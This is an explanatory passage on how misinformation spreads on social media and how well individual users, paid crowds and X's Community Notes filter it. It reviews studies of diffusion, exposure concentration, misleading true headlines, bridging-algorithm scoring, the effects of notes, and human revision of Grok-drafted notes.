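The same arithmetic gives some support to efforts to improve users' judgement. Pennycook and Rand found in surveys that accuracy prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by 10%. If actual resharing fell by as much, from 1% to 0.9%, the false post would get about 20 new shares in round 10 instead of 58, because the reduction compounds with each round. However, the large trial on Facebook found a much smaller effect than the surveys did.

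Real posts do not spread this neatly, because friends' audiences overlap, people lose interest, and a platform's software determines who sees what. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) cites research by Goel and colleagues showing that information seldom spreads virally, through long chains of people. A post can instead become popular because an account with a huge following publishes it. If an account has a million followers, its post could reach far more people without being reshared than the false post in the example did, so ordinary users' decisions about sharing would then matter much less.

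### How false rumours spread on Twitter

In the example, people reshare true posts more than false ones. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, found the opposite for rumours that fact-checkers had investigated. They collected about 126,000 chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017, each starting from a single tweet and together involving about 3 million people. They identified the chains by searching for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking websites, then tracing the tweet each reply was about and all its retweets.

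Vosoughi and colleagues found that true rumours rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false-rumour chains routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True rumours also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. False rumours were 70% more likely to be retweeted, after the researchers accounted for the original poster's followers, activity and other characteristics. Popularity does not explain the difference, because the people who spread false rumours had fewer followers on average. Bots do not explain it either, because the results were the same when the researchers removed automated accounts.

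The researchers suspected that novelty was part of the reason. They compared rumours with tweets that about 5,000 users could have seen in the previous 60 days, and found that false rumours resembled those tweets less than true ones did. Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise and disgust. This complicates the smell test, because a claim that doesn't fit what readers know may make them suspicious, but the surprise can also make them more tempted to pass it on.

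The study does not show that falsehoods spread further than true news in general. Its true items were rumours that someone thought worth checking, so it leaves out undisputed reports, such as football results. It probably also misses false posts that users ignored from the start, because few people would bother to check them or reply with a fact-check. If users stopped many falsehoods at that stage, the study could not detect it.

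Vosoughi and colleagues partly addressed the concern that fact-checkers' choice of stories had produced the result by using software to find rumours that no fact-checker had investigated. Three students checked 13,240 chains and agreed on 90% of them. False rumours again spread further and faster, which makes that explanation less likely, although the second sample also consisted of rumours.

Juul and Ugander (2021) later reanalysed the same chains in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade*. When they compared true and false chains of similar size, most of the reported differences in structure disappeared. The false chains had looked deeper and more viral mainly because they were larger. False rumours therefore do not seem to need an unusual pattern of spread, but more people still passed them on.

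Evidence from other platforms is mixed. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) found that fake news spread through longer chains than true news on the Chinese network Weibo. Differences in size might explain some of that too. On Facebook, Friggeri and colleagues had earlier studied about 4,000 rumours and found that true ones were shared more on average. Vosoughi and colleagues considered that result inconclusive because the sample was smaller and predated the rise in false news after 2013. Li and colleagues also note that the Twitter pattern does not appear on every platform, citing a study of Reddit.

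People who share reliable news may have different audiences from those who do not, a problem these studies could avoid by comparing links shared by the same person. According to PsyPost's *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower quality news*, people on every platform in a recent study engaged more with links to low-quality sources than with links to high-quality ones from the same user. If users were filtering out unreliable news, the high-quality links should have attracted more engagement. But a low-quality outlet can publish true stories, and people sometimes comment on a post to object to it.

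False and ambiguous stories can also return after people have lost interest in them. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity*, studied about 2 million tweets on 123 stories and counted how often interest in each story peaked. Ambiguity predicted repeated peaks better than falsehood did. Only nine stories had a mixed rating, and the models explained little of the variation, so the result is tentative. If it holds, some of the stories users see most often are also among the hardest for them to judge true or false, and each reappearance makes these stories more familiar.

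### Concentration among a minority of users

Some people see far more unreliable content than others, but the examples with Reader A treat every feed as the same. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, a collaboration between Meta and academic researchers, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) measured this exposure for all active American adults on the two platforms. They counted content from pages, groups, websites and public accounts that had repeatedly published misinformation.

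In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu reports that untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of the median user's content on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. However, nearly 80% of this content on Facebook went to about 53 million accounts, or 23% of users. On average, each of these accounts received about 13 times as much of it as each of the others. For the most exposed 2.5% of users, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

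These percentages are only a rough guide to how many posts are false, because untrustworthy sources can publish accurate posts and reliable ones can make mistakes. Still, they suggest that the same judgement can let through very different amounts of misinformation on different feeds. If 60% of 1,000 posts were false, Reader A would believe 180 false posts, compared with about three if 1.1% were false. People who choose to follow untrustworthy sources may well be less suspicious of them than Reader A. Pfänder and Altay found that people are much less sceptical of news that suits their politics.

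Sharing is concentrated too. *Investigating Italian disinformation spreading on Twitter* examined users who shared links to disinformation websites before the 2019 European elections. About 20% of these users, roughly 4,000 people, posted more than 90% of the 330,000 or so tweets. Twenty accounts each posted over 1,000 of them, while about 9,500 users posted just one. Castioni, Andrighetto and colleagues (2022), in *The voice of few, the opinions of many*, also found that a minority of accounts was responsible for most of the COVID-19 misinformation on Twitter.

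In the Italian case, better judgement among most sharers would have removed little of the content. If the less active 80% had stopped posting these links, fewer than 10% of the tweets would have disappeared. But other users can limit how far the heaviest sharers' posts spread by not following those accounts or not passing their posts on.

Concentration can also make average results misleading. A platform could accurately report that its typical user judges news well and sees very little misinformation, even if several million people had feeds full of it.

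### True stories that leave a false impression

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) studied misleading content that fact-checkers had not flagged. They wanted to know which stories on Facebook had discouraged Americans from getting vaccinated against COVID-19. They reasoned that a story's total effect depends on how persuasive it is and how many people see it, so they estimated the two separately.

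MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes the method. The researchers ran experiments in which people saw headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories and said whether they intended to get vaccinated. Other participants rated the same headlines on various qualities. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful. The researchers then used human ratings and language software to predict the effects of all 13,206 vaccine-related links that were widely viewed on Facebook during the first three months of vaccination. They combined these predictions with the number of views.

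*Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) reports experiments with 18,725 participants and estimates covering about 233 million Facebook users.

| | Stories flagged as misinformation | Unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect when someone saw one | Larger | Smaller |
| Views | 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links | Hundreds of millions |
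| Estimated fall in intention to get vaccinated, per user | 0.05 percentage points | 2.28 percentage points |

The estimates of the fall in intention come from CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research. Unflagged stories had about 46 times as much total effect as flagged ones because many more people saw them. The most viewed link was an article from a well-regarded news outlet about a doctor who died two weeks after receiving the vaccine. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories together.

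Readers who judged that headline true would have been right, since the doctor had died. But the headline implied that the vaccine was probably responsible, while the article acknowledged that the cause was uncertain. Among millions of vaccinated people, some will die of unrelated causes within two weeks, so a single death after vaccination is very weak evidence that the vaccine is dangerous. A reader who saw only the headline might not think of this.

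A true-or-false test therefore counts the harmful outcome, accepting the headline, as a correct answer. If Reader A's 950 true posts included 20 headlines of this kind, Reader A would accept 14 of them, and a reader with perfect sensitivity would accept all 20. Training that made people better at separating true statements from false ones would lead them to accept more of these headlines.

Users might filter misinformation better if they were asked different questions. Rand suggests that journalists should ask whether a headline is likely to create inaccurate perceptions, as well as whether it is false. Ordinary users might be able to answer a similar question, since participants' ratings of how harmful each headline made the vaccine look predicted the headline's effect. But users can notice that a headline makes a vaccine look harmful more easily than they can tell whether that impression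 is justified. An accurate report of a real side effect would also make the vaccine look harmful, and a user who rejected it would be worse informed.

The estimated effect on vaccination is less certain than the difference in views. The researchers measured intentions just after people had seen a headline in a survey, whereas Facebook users might scroll past it or soon forget it. The calculation also covers only links, so it omits videos, photographs and text that people posted directly on Facebook, as VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* points out. An exploratory analysis suggested that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical stories. That figure depends on all the earlier steps and is best read as an upper estimate.

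Flagged stories may also have had few views partly because Facebook reduced the reach of posts that its fact-checking partners rated false. Their small share of views therefore does not show how far they would have spread if users had been the only filter.

Fact-checkers also miss many outright falsehoods. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) examined false, misleading or unsubstantiated stories about the 2022 American midterm elections on Twitter. Fact-checkers covered fewer than half of them, and those they covered were not representative of the rest. The type of claim a story made was a better guide to whether they checked it than how widely it had spread. Measures of exposure that rely on fact-checkers' verdicts therefore leave out an unknown amount of misinformation.

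### Whether the danger is overstated

Many researchers think that public debate exaggerates how much misinformation people see and how much harm it does. If they are right, users may not need to be excellent at filtering it. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, identify three common mistakes: believing that average exposure is high, that algorithms are largely responsible for it, and that social media is a primary cause of wider social problems.

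They also argue that large numbers mean little without a comparison. In one of the Twitter campaigns that Roozenbeek and colleagues studied, users assigned to see the video posted 39,055 tweets with links to unreliable websites, about 0.47% of their 8.2 million tweets with links. Most people also use social media for things other than news, so news is a small part of what they see, and unreliable news is a small part of that.

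People exposed to a false story don't necessarily believe it. They may read it without taking it seriously, or share it to mock it. Those who do believe it may not have changed their minds. Magdalena Wojcieszak, who worked on the Meta study, says in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* that people who encounter such content already hold strong views and may look for material that supports them, which is much the same point Mercier makes. Surveys can also exaggerate false beliefs if they don't offer a "don't know" option and then count guesses as beliefs.

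The experiment by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues is the most direct test of what happens when a platform removes such content. For about three months around the 2020 election, the researchers removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of the nearly 16,000 users who had agreed to take part, which reduced exposure by about 70%. They found no measurable effects on numerous outcomes, including belief in false claims and the ability to tell true from false. This held even among people who had previously seen a lot of this content, although the estimates for that group were less precise.

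This result fits two explanations. Users may have already recognised the posts as unreliable, so removing them made no difference. Or they may have believed the posts, but had formed the same beliefs long before and kept hearing similar claims from friends, politicians and television. The first explanation would suggest that users' intuition works, while the second would mean it had failed before the experiment began. The experiment does not distinguish between the two, though Wojcieszak's explanation is closer to the second.

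The experiment also changed less than the 70% figure suggests. Rizoiu points out that it removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day. Meta had also introduced 63 emergency measures to limit falsehoods for everyone, so the comparison group had cleaner feeds than usual. A source counted as trustworthy unless fact-checkers had caught it twice. Of the 30 researchers, 12 were current or former Meta employees, although the lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text.

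Li and colleagues, including Garrett and Bond, asked whether people judge news less well when they spend more time on social media. They surveyed one panel of Americans five times during the 2020 election campaign and another seven times during the pandemic. As in Garrett and Bond's earlier study, they chose stories that had recently attracted high engagement. They also had records of the websites and apps used by 624 participants in the first panel and 1,010 in the second.

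Because the same people answered repeatedly, the researchers could compare each person's judgement at times of heavier and lighter use. They found no significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones when they used Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram more, including among people who called a platform their most important source of news. People who reported using YouTube more did slightly better, as did those who reported using Twitter more during the pandemic, but neither link was significant in the tracking records.

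This is good evidence against the idea that spending time on major platforms steadily damages most people's judgement. It is weaker evidence that those people can act as a filter. Their average of about 0.75 did not fall, but it is close to the ability of Reader A, who lets through 15 of 50 false posts and doubts 285 true ones. The study measured time spent on each platform, but not what people saw or shared there. Li and colleagues accept that the results might differ for the small group that consumes most false information, or on platforms with little moderation.

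Li and colleagues report that earlier experiments paying people to leave Facebook also had mixed results. In 2018, people who stayed away for a month had less accurate knowledge of politics. In 2020, people who left knew less about current events, but they were better at telling true claims from false ones and believed three false claims modestly less. Social media seems to give people both accurate and inaccurate information, so leaving it removes some of each.

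The evidence that misinformation has little effect mostly concerns different content from the estimate that misleading stories substantially reduced people's willingness to get vaccinated. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed posts from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught publishing falsehoods. They would have left the headline about the doctor in people's feeds, because it came from a respected outlet. Both findings could therefore be correct, with the worst sources changing few minds and misleading stories from better ones changing many.

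Low exposure is also weak evidence that users have been doing the filtering. Some do protect themselves by choosing reliable sources, but many have little interest in politics. Meta's fact-checking programme was also still running in the United States in 2020 and 2021, when researchers collected most of these data. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge, according to Rizoiu, that exposure to falsehoods "could increase considerably" now that the programme has ended there.

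## Combining the judgements of many users

A platform can ask many users to judge a post and use their average rating or majority view. Their different mistakes partly cancel out, but a mistake that most of them share will remain in the combined result.

### When a majority does better than one person

Suppose 11 people each have a 70% chance of judging a post correctly, and none of them influences the others. The chance that exactly k of them are right is:

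C(11, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 11. A majority needs at least six, so adding up the results for k = 6 to k = 11 gives the chance that the majority is right, about 92%.

Combining judgements can reduce accuracy when a falsehood is plausible. If each person has only a 40% chance of recognising it as false, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and the platform would do better to ask one person at random.

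Most feeds contain both easy and hard posts. Suppose people are right 80% of the time about three-quarters of posts and 40% of the time about the rest, so that each person is still right 70% of the time overall. The table shows how often a majority would be right:

| Number of judges | 70% right on every post | 40% right on every post | Mixture of easy and hard posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
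| 11 | 92% | 25% | 80% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% | 76% |

On the mixture of easy and hard posts, 101 judges do worse than 11. Eleven judges already get about 99% of the easy posts right, so a larger group gains little on those, and 101 judges get nearly all the hard posts wrong.

People can also share errors because they support the same party, read the same misleading report or copy each other. If n people rate a post, the variance of the error in their average rating is:

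σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Here σ² is the variance of one person's error, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. If ρ is 0, the error of the average shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If ρ is 0.2, the average of 11 people is only about as precise as the average of four independent people, and no group of any size can be more precise than five independent people.

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, describe a judgement as the sum of the truth, an error shared by the person's group, and individual noise. Averaging removes the noise but leaves the shared error. They paid American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate how misleading 368 articles were. Among workers who had to search for evidence before rating, the ratings of two individuals correlated at 0.47, while the averages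 of two random groups of 18 correlated at 0.94. The correlation was lower, at 0.88, between the averages of 18 liberals and 18 conservatives, so each side had some errors or knowledge that the other did not share.

The combined judgement of 18 workers had a correlation of only 0.74 with a single journalist's. But journalists also disagreed with each other, and the correlation between any two of them was 0.65. Even a perfect measure of the journalists' shared view would correlate with one journalist's judgement at only about 0.81, the square root of 0.65. The workers' shared errors therefore explain only a small part of the difference between 0.94 and 0.74.

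### Crowds compared with fact-checkers

The best-known evidence for crowds comes from Allen and colleagues, whose participants judged Facebook's articles from the headline and opening sentence alone. The researchers averaged the ratings of groups with equal numbers from each political side. When participants saw the publisher's name, the average rating of eight people correlated at 0.58 with the average rating of the three fact-checkers. Without the name, the average rating of 12 people correlated at 0.57. Neither correlation was significantly lower than the 0.62 correlation among the fact-checkers' ratings.

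This comparison slightly favours the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers is more stable than one fact-checker's rating. When 22 people saw the publisher's name, their combined ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with that average, higher than the 0.62 between fact-checkers. If the fact-checkers were equally consistent, though, 0.66 with their average corresponds to only about 0.57 with one of them.

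Given a random true article and a random article that was not true, groups of 26 people who saw the publisher's name rated the true one higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, and between 74% and 78% for the rest. These results are strong evidence that quick judgements contain useful information, even when the individuals who make them are often wrong. The method costs only about $0.90 per story, according to MIT News.

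Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) reported less encouraging results in *Moderating with the Mob*. Several of them also worked on the search experiments by Aslett and colleagues. They chose new stories in much the same way, but only from low-quality outlets. About 90 Americans and a group of professional fact-checkers evaluated each of 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication.

*A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) reports that one fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. The majority verdict of ordinary participants matched the fact-checkers less than 63% of the time, and still only 64% when the crowd was limited to people who knew a lot about politics. The best machine-learning methods, which used participants' answers as input, reached 68%, close to the fact-checkers' 69.4% on the same articles.

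If each person had independently had a 60% chance of judging each story correctly, a majority vote of 25 people would have been right about 85% of the time. The actual result was much lower, which suggests that many of the stories misled most participants, although disagreement among the fact-checkers accounts for some of the shortfall.

Sanderson and Tucker give three reasons why their results differ from those of Allen and colleagues:

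- Facebook's articles came from both mainstream and low-quality outlets. Participants could use an outlet's reputation to separate them, which helps much less when every outlet is doubtful.
- Many of Facebook's articles were months or years old, so participants may have known how the story turned out.
- Allen and colleagues showed only the headline and opening sentence, while Godel and colleagues sent people the full article.

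The studies also measured accuracy differently. One used a correlation, which is high when the crowd puts articles in roughly the right order, while Godel and colleagues counted how often the crowd reached the right verdict. The two studies therefore contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. A platform could use a crowd to choose which articles fact-checkers should look at first, even if it would be wrong to let the crowd decide whether a story published yesterday is true.

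Resnick and colleagues used articles from both studies and compared crowds with a single journalist each time, which avoids the problem of the steadier target. One group of workers only opened the article, a second also had to search for evidence and submit the best link, and a third looked at links that earlier workers had found.

| | No search | Own search | Links found by others |
|---|---|---|---|
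| Correlation between liberal and conservative averages | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Workers needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Workers needed to match two journalists | more than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Workers needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |

The averaged ratings of about eight workers who did not search predicted a journalist's rating as well as another journalist's did, which supports Allen and colleagues. But adding more workers soon stopped helping, and even 54 could not match two journalists. By then, averaging had removed most of the random error, leaving the errors that workers shared.

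Workers who read the same links agreed with each other more than those who searched separately, but large groups of them were worse at predicting a journalist's rating. Resnick and colleagues think the shared links led people to make the same errors. Agreement can therefore rise while accuracy falls, and a platform that has only the ratings would see just the rise in agreement.

The benefit of searching seems to conflict with the finding by Aslett and colleagues that searching made people more likely to believe false articles. Searchers in the experiment by Resnick and colleagues had to submit evidence, which may have made them more careful. They were also a more select group, since 28% of those assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those who did not have to search. The articles they judged were all at least a few weeks old.

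### How Community Notes works

The people in these experiments were paid to rate articles they were given, whereas users of a platform choose what to rate, if they rate anything. According to ZME Science, David Rand, who worked with Allen, worries less about zealots than about nobody taking part. He calls this "a classic public goods problem", in which everyone benefits from the ratings but few have a reason to provide them.

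Community Notes on X is the largest test of whether volunteers will do the work. YouTube, TikTok and Meta have since introduced similar systems. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, describe how a note gets onto a post:

1. A user joins with an account that is at least six months old, has a verified phone number and has no recent violations. New members can only rate notes, and they earn the right to write them by rating reliably.
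2. A member who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note with context and sources. At this point only other members can see it, and its status is "Needs More Ratings".
3. Other members rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.
4. An algorithm repeatedly checks whether members who have usually disagreed in the past both find the note helpful. If they do, X shows the note to everyone under the post.

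The fourth step uses a bridging algorithm, a rule that rewards agreement between opposing camps instead of counting votes. Suppose one note has 18 "helpful" ratings from one camp and two "not helpful" ratings from the other. Another note has ten ratings from each camp, with eight "helpful" ratings in each. A simple vote would favour the first note, by 90% to 80%, but the bridging algorithm favours the second because it has support from both camps.

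X does not ask members about their politics. It infers who disagrees with whom from their ratings, using a model that predicts the rating that member u will give to note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The number μ is the general level of ratings, and iᵤ is how generously the member usually rates. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the member and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The number iₙ is the support for the note that neither generosity nor shared viewpoint explains. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the main conditions for displaying a note are that iₙ is at least 0.40 and fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

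The model also pulls iₙ towards zero when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte shows that it equals approximately:

iₙ = r × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings, and r is the average amount by which they exceed what the rest of the model predicts. A note with an r of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, while a note with an r of 0.5 needs 36. This requirement protects against a handful of friends rating each other's notes, but it also keeps a good note hidden if too few people rate it. Since late 2025, X has also used an additional scoring model that allows notes to appear with fewer ratings.

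In terms of the model by Resnick and colleagues, the bridging algorithm is meant to remove individual noise and the errors shared within each political camp. It cannot remove an error that both camps share. It also allows for only one kind of disagreement. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings, found a second scale on which members differ, and interpreted it as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided members politically, X published 71.5% of those that divided them least on this second scale and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful.

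The ratings are also not a broad sample of users' opinions. Nudo and colleagues found that about 20% of raters supply about 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters are more politically polarised than the rest. When they reran the algorithm without a few of these raters, the set of published notes changed substantially.

The notes that do appear seem to be mostly accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on that subject to be accurate. But contributors consult sources when they write notes, and often use the work of professional fact-checkers, so the accuracy of their notes is weak evidence about their intuition.

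### How much a note reduces the spread of a post

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts on X for which someone had proposed a note between March and June 2023. They compared each post that received a public note with an average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, weighted to match the noted post's history of views, likes, replies and reposts until the note appeared. Any later difference is probably due to the note. As a check, they pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier and found no effect during that hour.

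Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, compared noted posts with similar posts without notes over a longer period, from October 2022 to June 2024. The published estimates differ widely, mostly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | What it measures | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| X's own experiment | Individual users' decisions to like or repost | 25% to 34% |
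| Slaughter and colleagues | Reposts in the 48 hours after the note appeared | 46.1% |
| Chuai and colleagues | Reposts in the 12 hours after the note appeared | 61.2% |
| Slaughter and colleagues | All reposts since the post went up | 11.6% |
| Chuai and colleagues | All reposts in the post's first 36 hours | 14.9% |

X's experiment found the smallest effect after a note because it measured single decisions, whereas reductions compound as a post passes from person to person. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes shortened long chains of sharing by more than the fall in total reposts would predict, which fits this explanation.

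The gap between 46.1% and 61.2% is harder to explain. Chuai and colleagues found that the effect of notes grew in the months after the system's launch, and their data run a year later. They also found weaker effects for influential accounts, whose posts weigh heavily in the totals that Slaughter and colleagues compared. Differences in statistical method may explain the rest.

The figures for all reposts are much lower because notes appear late. The numbers in Slaughter and colleagues imply that about three-quarters of an average post's eventual reposts had already happened when the note appeared. In the data of Chuai and colleagues, half of a post's reposts in the first 36 hours came within 6.25 hours, but the median note took 18.1 hours to appear. The mean was longer, at 62.9 hours, because some notes appeared on old posts. Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes shown two hours after posting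 would have prevented 52.3% of all reposts.

Even the overall figure depends on the method of averaging. In Chuai and colleagues' analysis, posts lost an average of 14.9% of their reposts, but the average number of reposts per post fell from a predicted 2,222 to 1,792, or by about 19%. For estimating how much misinformation users can keep from spreading, a range of roughly 12% to 19% for posts that receive a note is more relevant than 46% or 61%.

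Notes can help without stopping a post from spreading. In the study by Slaughter and colleagues, views fell by only 13.5% after a note appeared, so many people still saw the post, but with an explanation attached. *Trust the crowd* reports that crowd fact-checks reduce confidence in misinformation as much as expert ones do. Notes also nearly doubled the odds that authors deleted their posts.

Notes do not seem to make the people they correct more careful afterwards. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared, or would have appeared. They found no significant overall change in how much people posted or in how many of their posts a language model classified as misleading. The quarter of accounts that had been most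 misleading before the note posted 10.2% more after it, but this subgroup result is less secure than the overall finding.

### How many posts get a note

All these effects apply only to posts on which a note appears, and most never get one, though the figures vary. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) cites Mohammadi and colleagues' analysis of four years of data, and Laprevotte cites another analysis in which 91% of posts with a proposed note never showed one.

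| What the figure counts | Share with a public note |
|---|---|
| Posts with a proposed note, March to June 2023 (Slaughter and colleagues) | 16.9% |
| Posts with a proposed note, over four years (Mohammadi and colleagues) | 13.55% |
| Posts with a proposed note (cited by Laprevotte) | 9% |
| Vaccine posts with a proposed note, January 2024 to June 2025 (Wack and colleagues) | 6.9% |
| Individual notes on X (Laprevotte) | 9% |
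| Individual notes on Meta's platforms (Laprevotte) | 6% |

A post can have several proposed notes, so the share of notes that appear is not the same as the share of posts that show one. The figures also cover different periods and subjects. Wack and colleagues also left out posts that had disappeared by August 2025. Users often delete their post after it receives a note, so the 6.9% figure is probably somewhat too low.

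A low share is not in itself a failure, because some proposed notes are wrong or criticise accurate posts. A better test counts only accurate notes. Wack and colleagues report that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that X never showed 74% of the accurate notes about the 2024 American election. None of these figures includes misleading posts for which nobody proposed a note.

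Many notes fail for lack of ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met every other main condition but scored too low. About a third of them would have qualified if they had received more ratings like those they already had. Of the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day. The shortage is worse in small languages. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.76% of Greek notes, but would have published 11.68% if they had received as many ratings as other notes.

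### Claims that are hard to check

Wack and colleagues asked whether the missing notes follow a pattern. They suspected that volunteers avoid mental effort, like the readers in *Lazy, not biased*, and so skip notes about plausible claims that take work to evaluate.

The researchers collected posts on X about COVID-19 vaccines from January 2024 to June 2025 that had a proposed note calling them misleading. They then asked 382 Americans to rate about 15 posts each, without seeing the notes. Two people rated each post on five-point scales for how believable it was, how believable others would find it, and how difficult it would be to fact-check. After the researchers removed posts that neither person thought made a claim about vaccines, 2,250 remained.

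Posts that people rated easiest to check received a public note 9.3% of the time, compared with 5.0% for those they rated hardest. Each extra point of difficulty cut the odds of a note by about 19%, adjusting for the post's likes and reposts and its author's follower count.

The difference arose at the rating stage. People proposed about as many notes on the harder claims, but other members rated those notes less often. With each extra point of difficulty, the leading note received about 6.5 fewer ratings, including five fewer "helpful" ones. The number of "not helpful" ratings did not change significantly. Wack and colleagues conclude that raters avoided hard claims rather than disagreeing about them.

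People also found posts more believable when they thought them harder to check. The average believability rating was 1.70 out of 5 for the posts they thought easiest to check and 2.80 for those they thought hardest. About one in 22 of the posts that were both hard to check and believable received a note, compared with roughly one in nine of those that were easy to check. Users as a group were therefore least likely to correct the false claims that individuals found most believable.

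The pattern could also arise because hard-to-check claims are more often true, in which case raters would be right to hold back, or because the notes on them are worse. Wack and colleagues tested the first explanation by having a language model with web search check all 2,250 posts. It did not judge the harder ones significantly more likely to be true, and it took longer to check them, which suggests that they really were harder. Note quality probably explains some of the difference, since notes on harder claims contained slightly fewer links and raters more often said that they missed key points, but the fall in the number of ratings was much larger.

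The evidence has other weaknesses. Only 155 of the posts received a note. The two people who rated a post barely agreed on how hard it would be to check, although random disagreement usually makes a real link look weaker. The survey participants were not Community Notes raters, and the posts covered one subject. Wack and colleagues estimate that removing the penalty for difficulty would have prevented about 58,000 reposts in their sample, but they use a 46% reduction that applies only to reposts made after a note appears. If they applied that percentage to all of a post's reposts, their estimate is too high, and using the 11.6% reduction over a post's lifetime would give about 15,000.

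"Laziness" may also be unfair to raters. Someone who cannot tell whether a note is right does better to skip it than to guess. In the example of 11 judges who are each right 40% of the time, adding more judges like them makes the verdict less likely to be right. So X would need more raters who have checked the claim, and a reminder that only produced more ratings might not help. Wack and colleagues suggest sending plausible claims with few ratings to professional fact-checkers, and giving raters more credit for difficult work.

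Ordinary people's ideas about what to moderate may add to the problem. In *Misaligned Moderation?*, a working paper by Jalbert and Wack (2026) described by Wack and colleagues, participants preferred to remove implausible false content, but only removing plausible content reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Absurd posts are easy to recognise as false, so people want them removed, but few readers would have believed them anyway. If users decide what to flag in the same way, they will spend most of their effort on the posts that do the least harm. The finding comes from one unpublished study of conspiracy beliefs, so it needs repeating on other subjects.

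### Corrections in replies

Users can correct each other without a notes system. Anyone can reply that a post is false, and the reply appears at once, without approval from members of opposing camps.

In *The Power of the Crowd*, Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues tested such replies in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, with more than 170,000 observations on subjects such as COVID-19, climate change and 5G. People rated a false story as less accurate when a user comment corrected it, but they also rated a true story as less accurate when a comment wrongly called it false. The researchers found signs that what readers had read last influenced them, and little sign that they weighed the correction carefully.

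A reply is therefore only as accurate as the commenter's judgement. If Reader A from the earlier sections replied to every post they doubted on a feed where 5% of posts were false, most of their corrections would be mistaken. Real users comment on far fewer posts, presumably those they feel surest about, but people who feel sure are often wrong. A bridging algorithm would hide many of the mistaken corrections, but it would add a delay.

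Replying to a false post with a correction may also lead its author to share worse content, even if it helps onlookers. Chuai, Renault and colleagues cite a field experiment on X in which people who had shared false political news received a direct correction. Afterwards, their reposts became lower in quality, more partisan and more toxic, while their original posts did not change.

### Notes written by AI

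Since mid-2025 X has let outside developers run AI programs that write notes. People still rate these notes, which must meet the same conditions for display as any others. In February 2026 X added Collaborative Notes, in which X's language model Grok drafts a note when an experienced contributor flags a post. Members rate the draft and suggest changes, and Grok may then revise it.

In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May 2026, covering 10,600 posts, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected a fact, added context or criticised a source, and least likely to adopt opinions about whether the post needed a note. Revised notes were generally more helpful, especially when someone had challenged the previous draft's main claim.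 People contributed knowledge the model lacked, which is a better use of a crowd than asking for its first impression.

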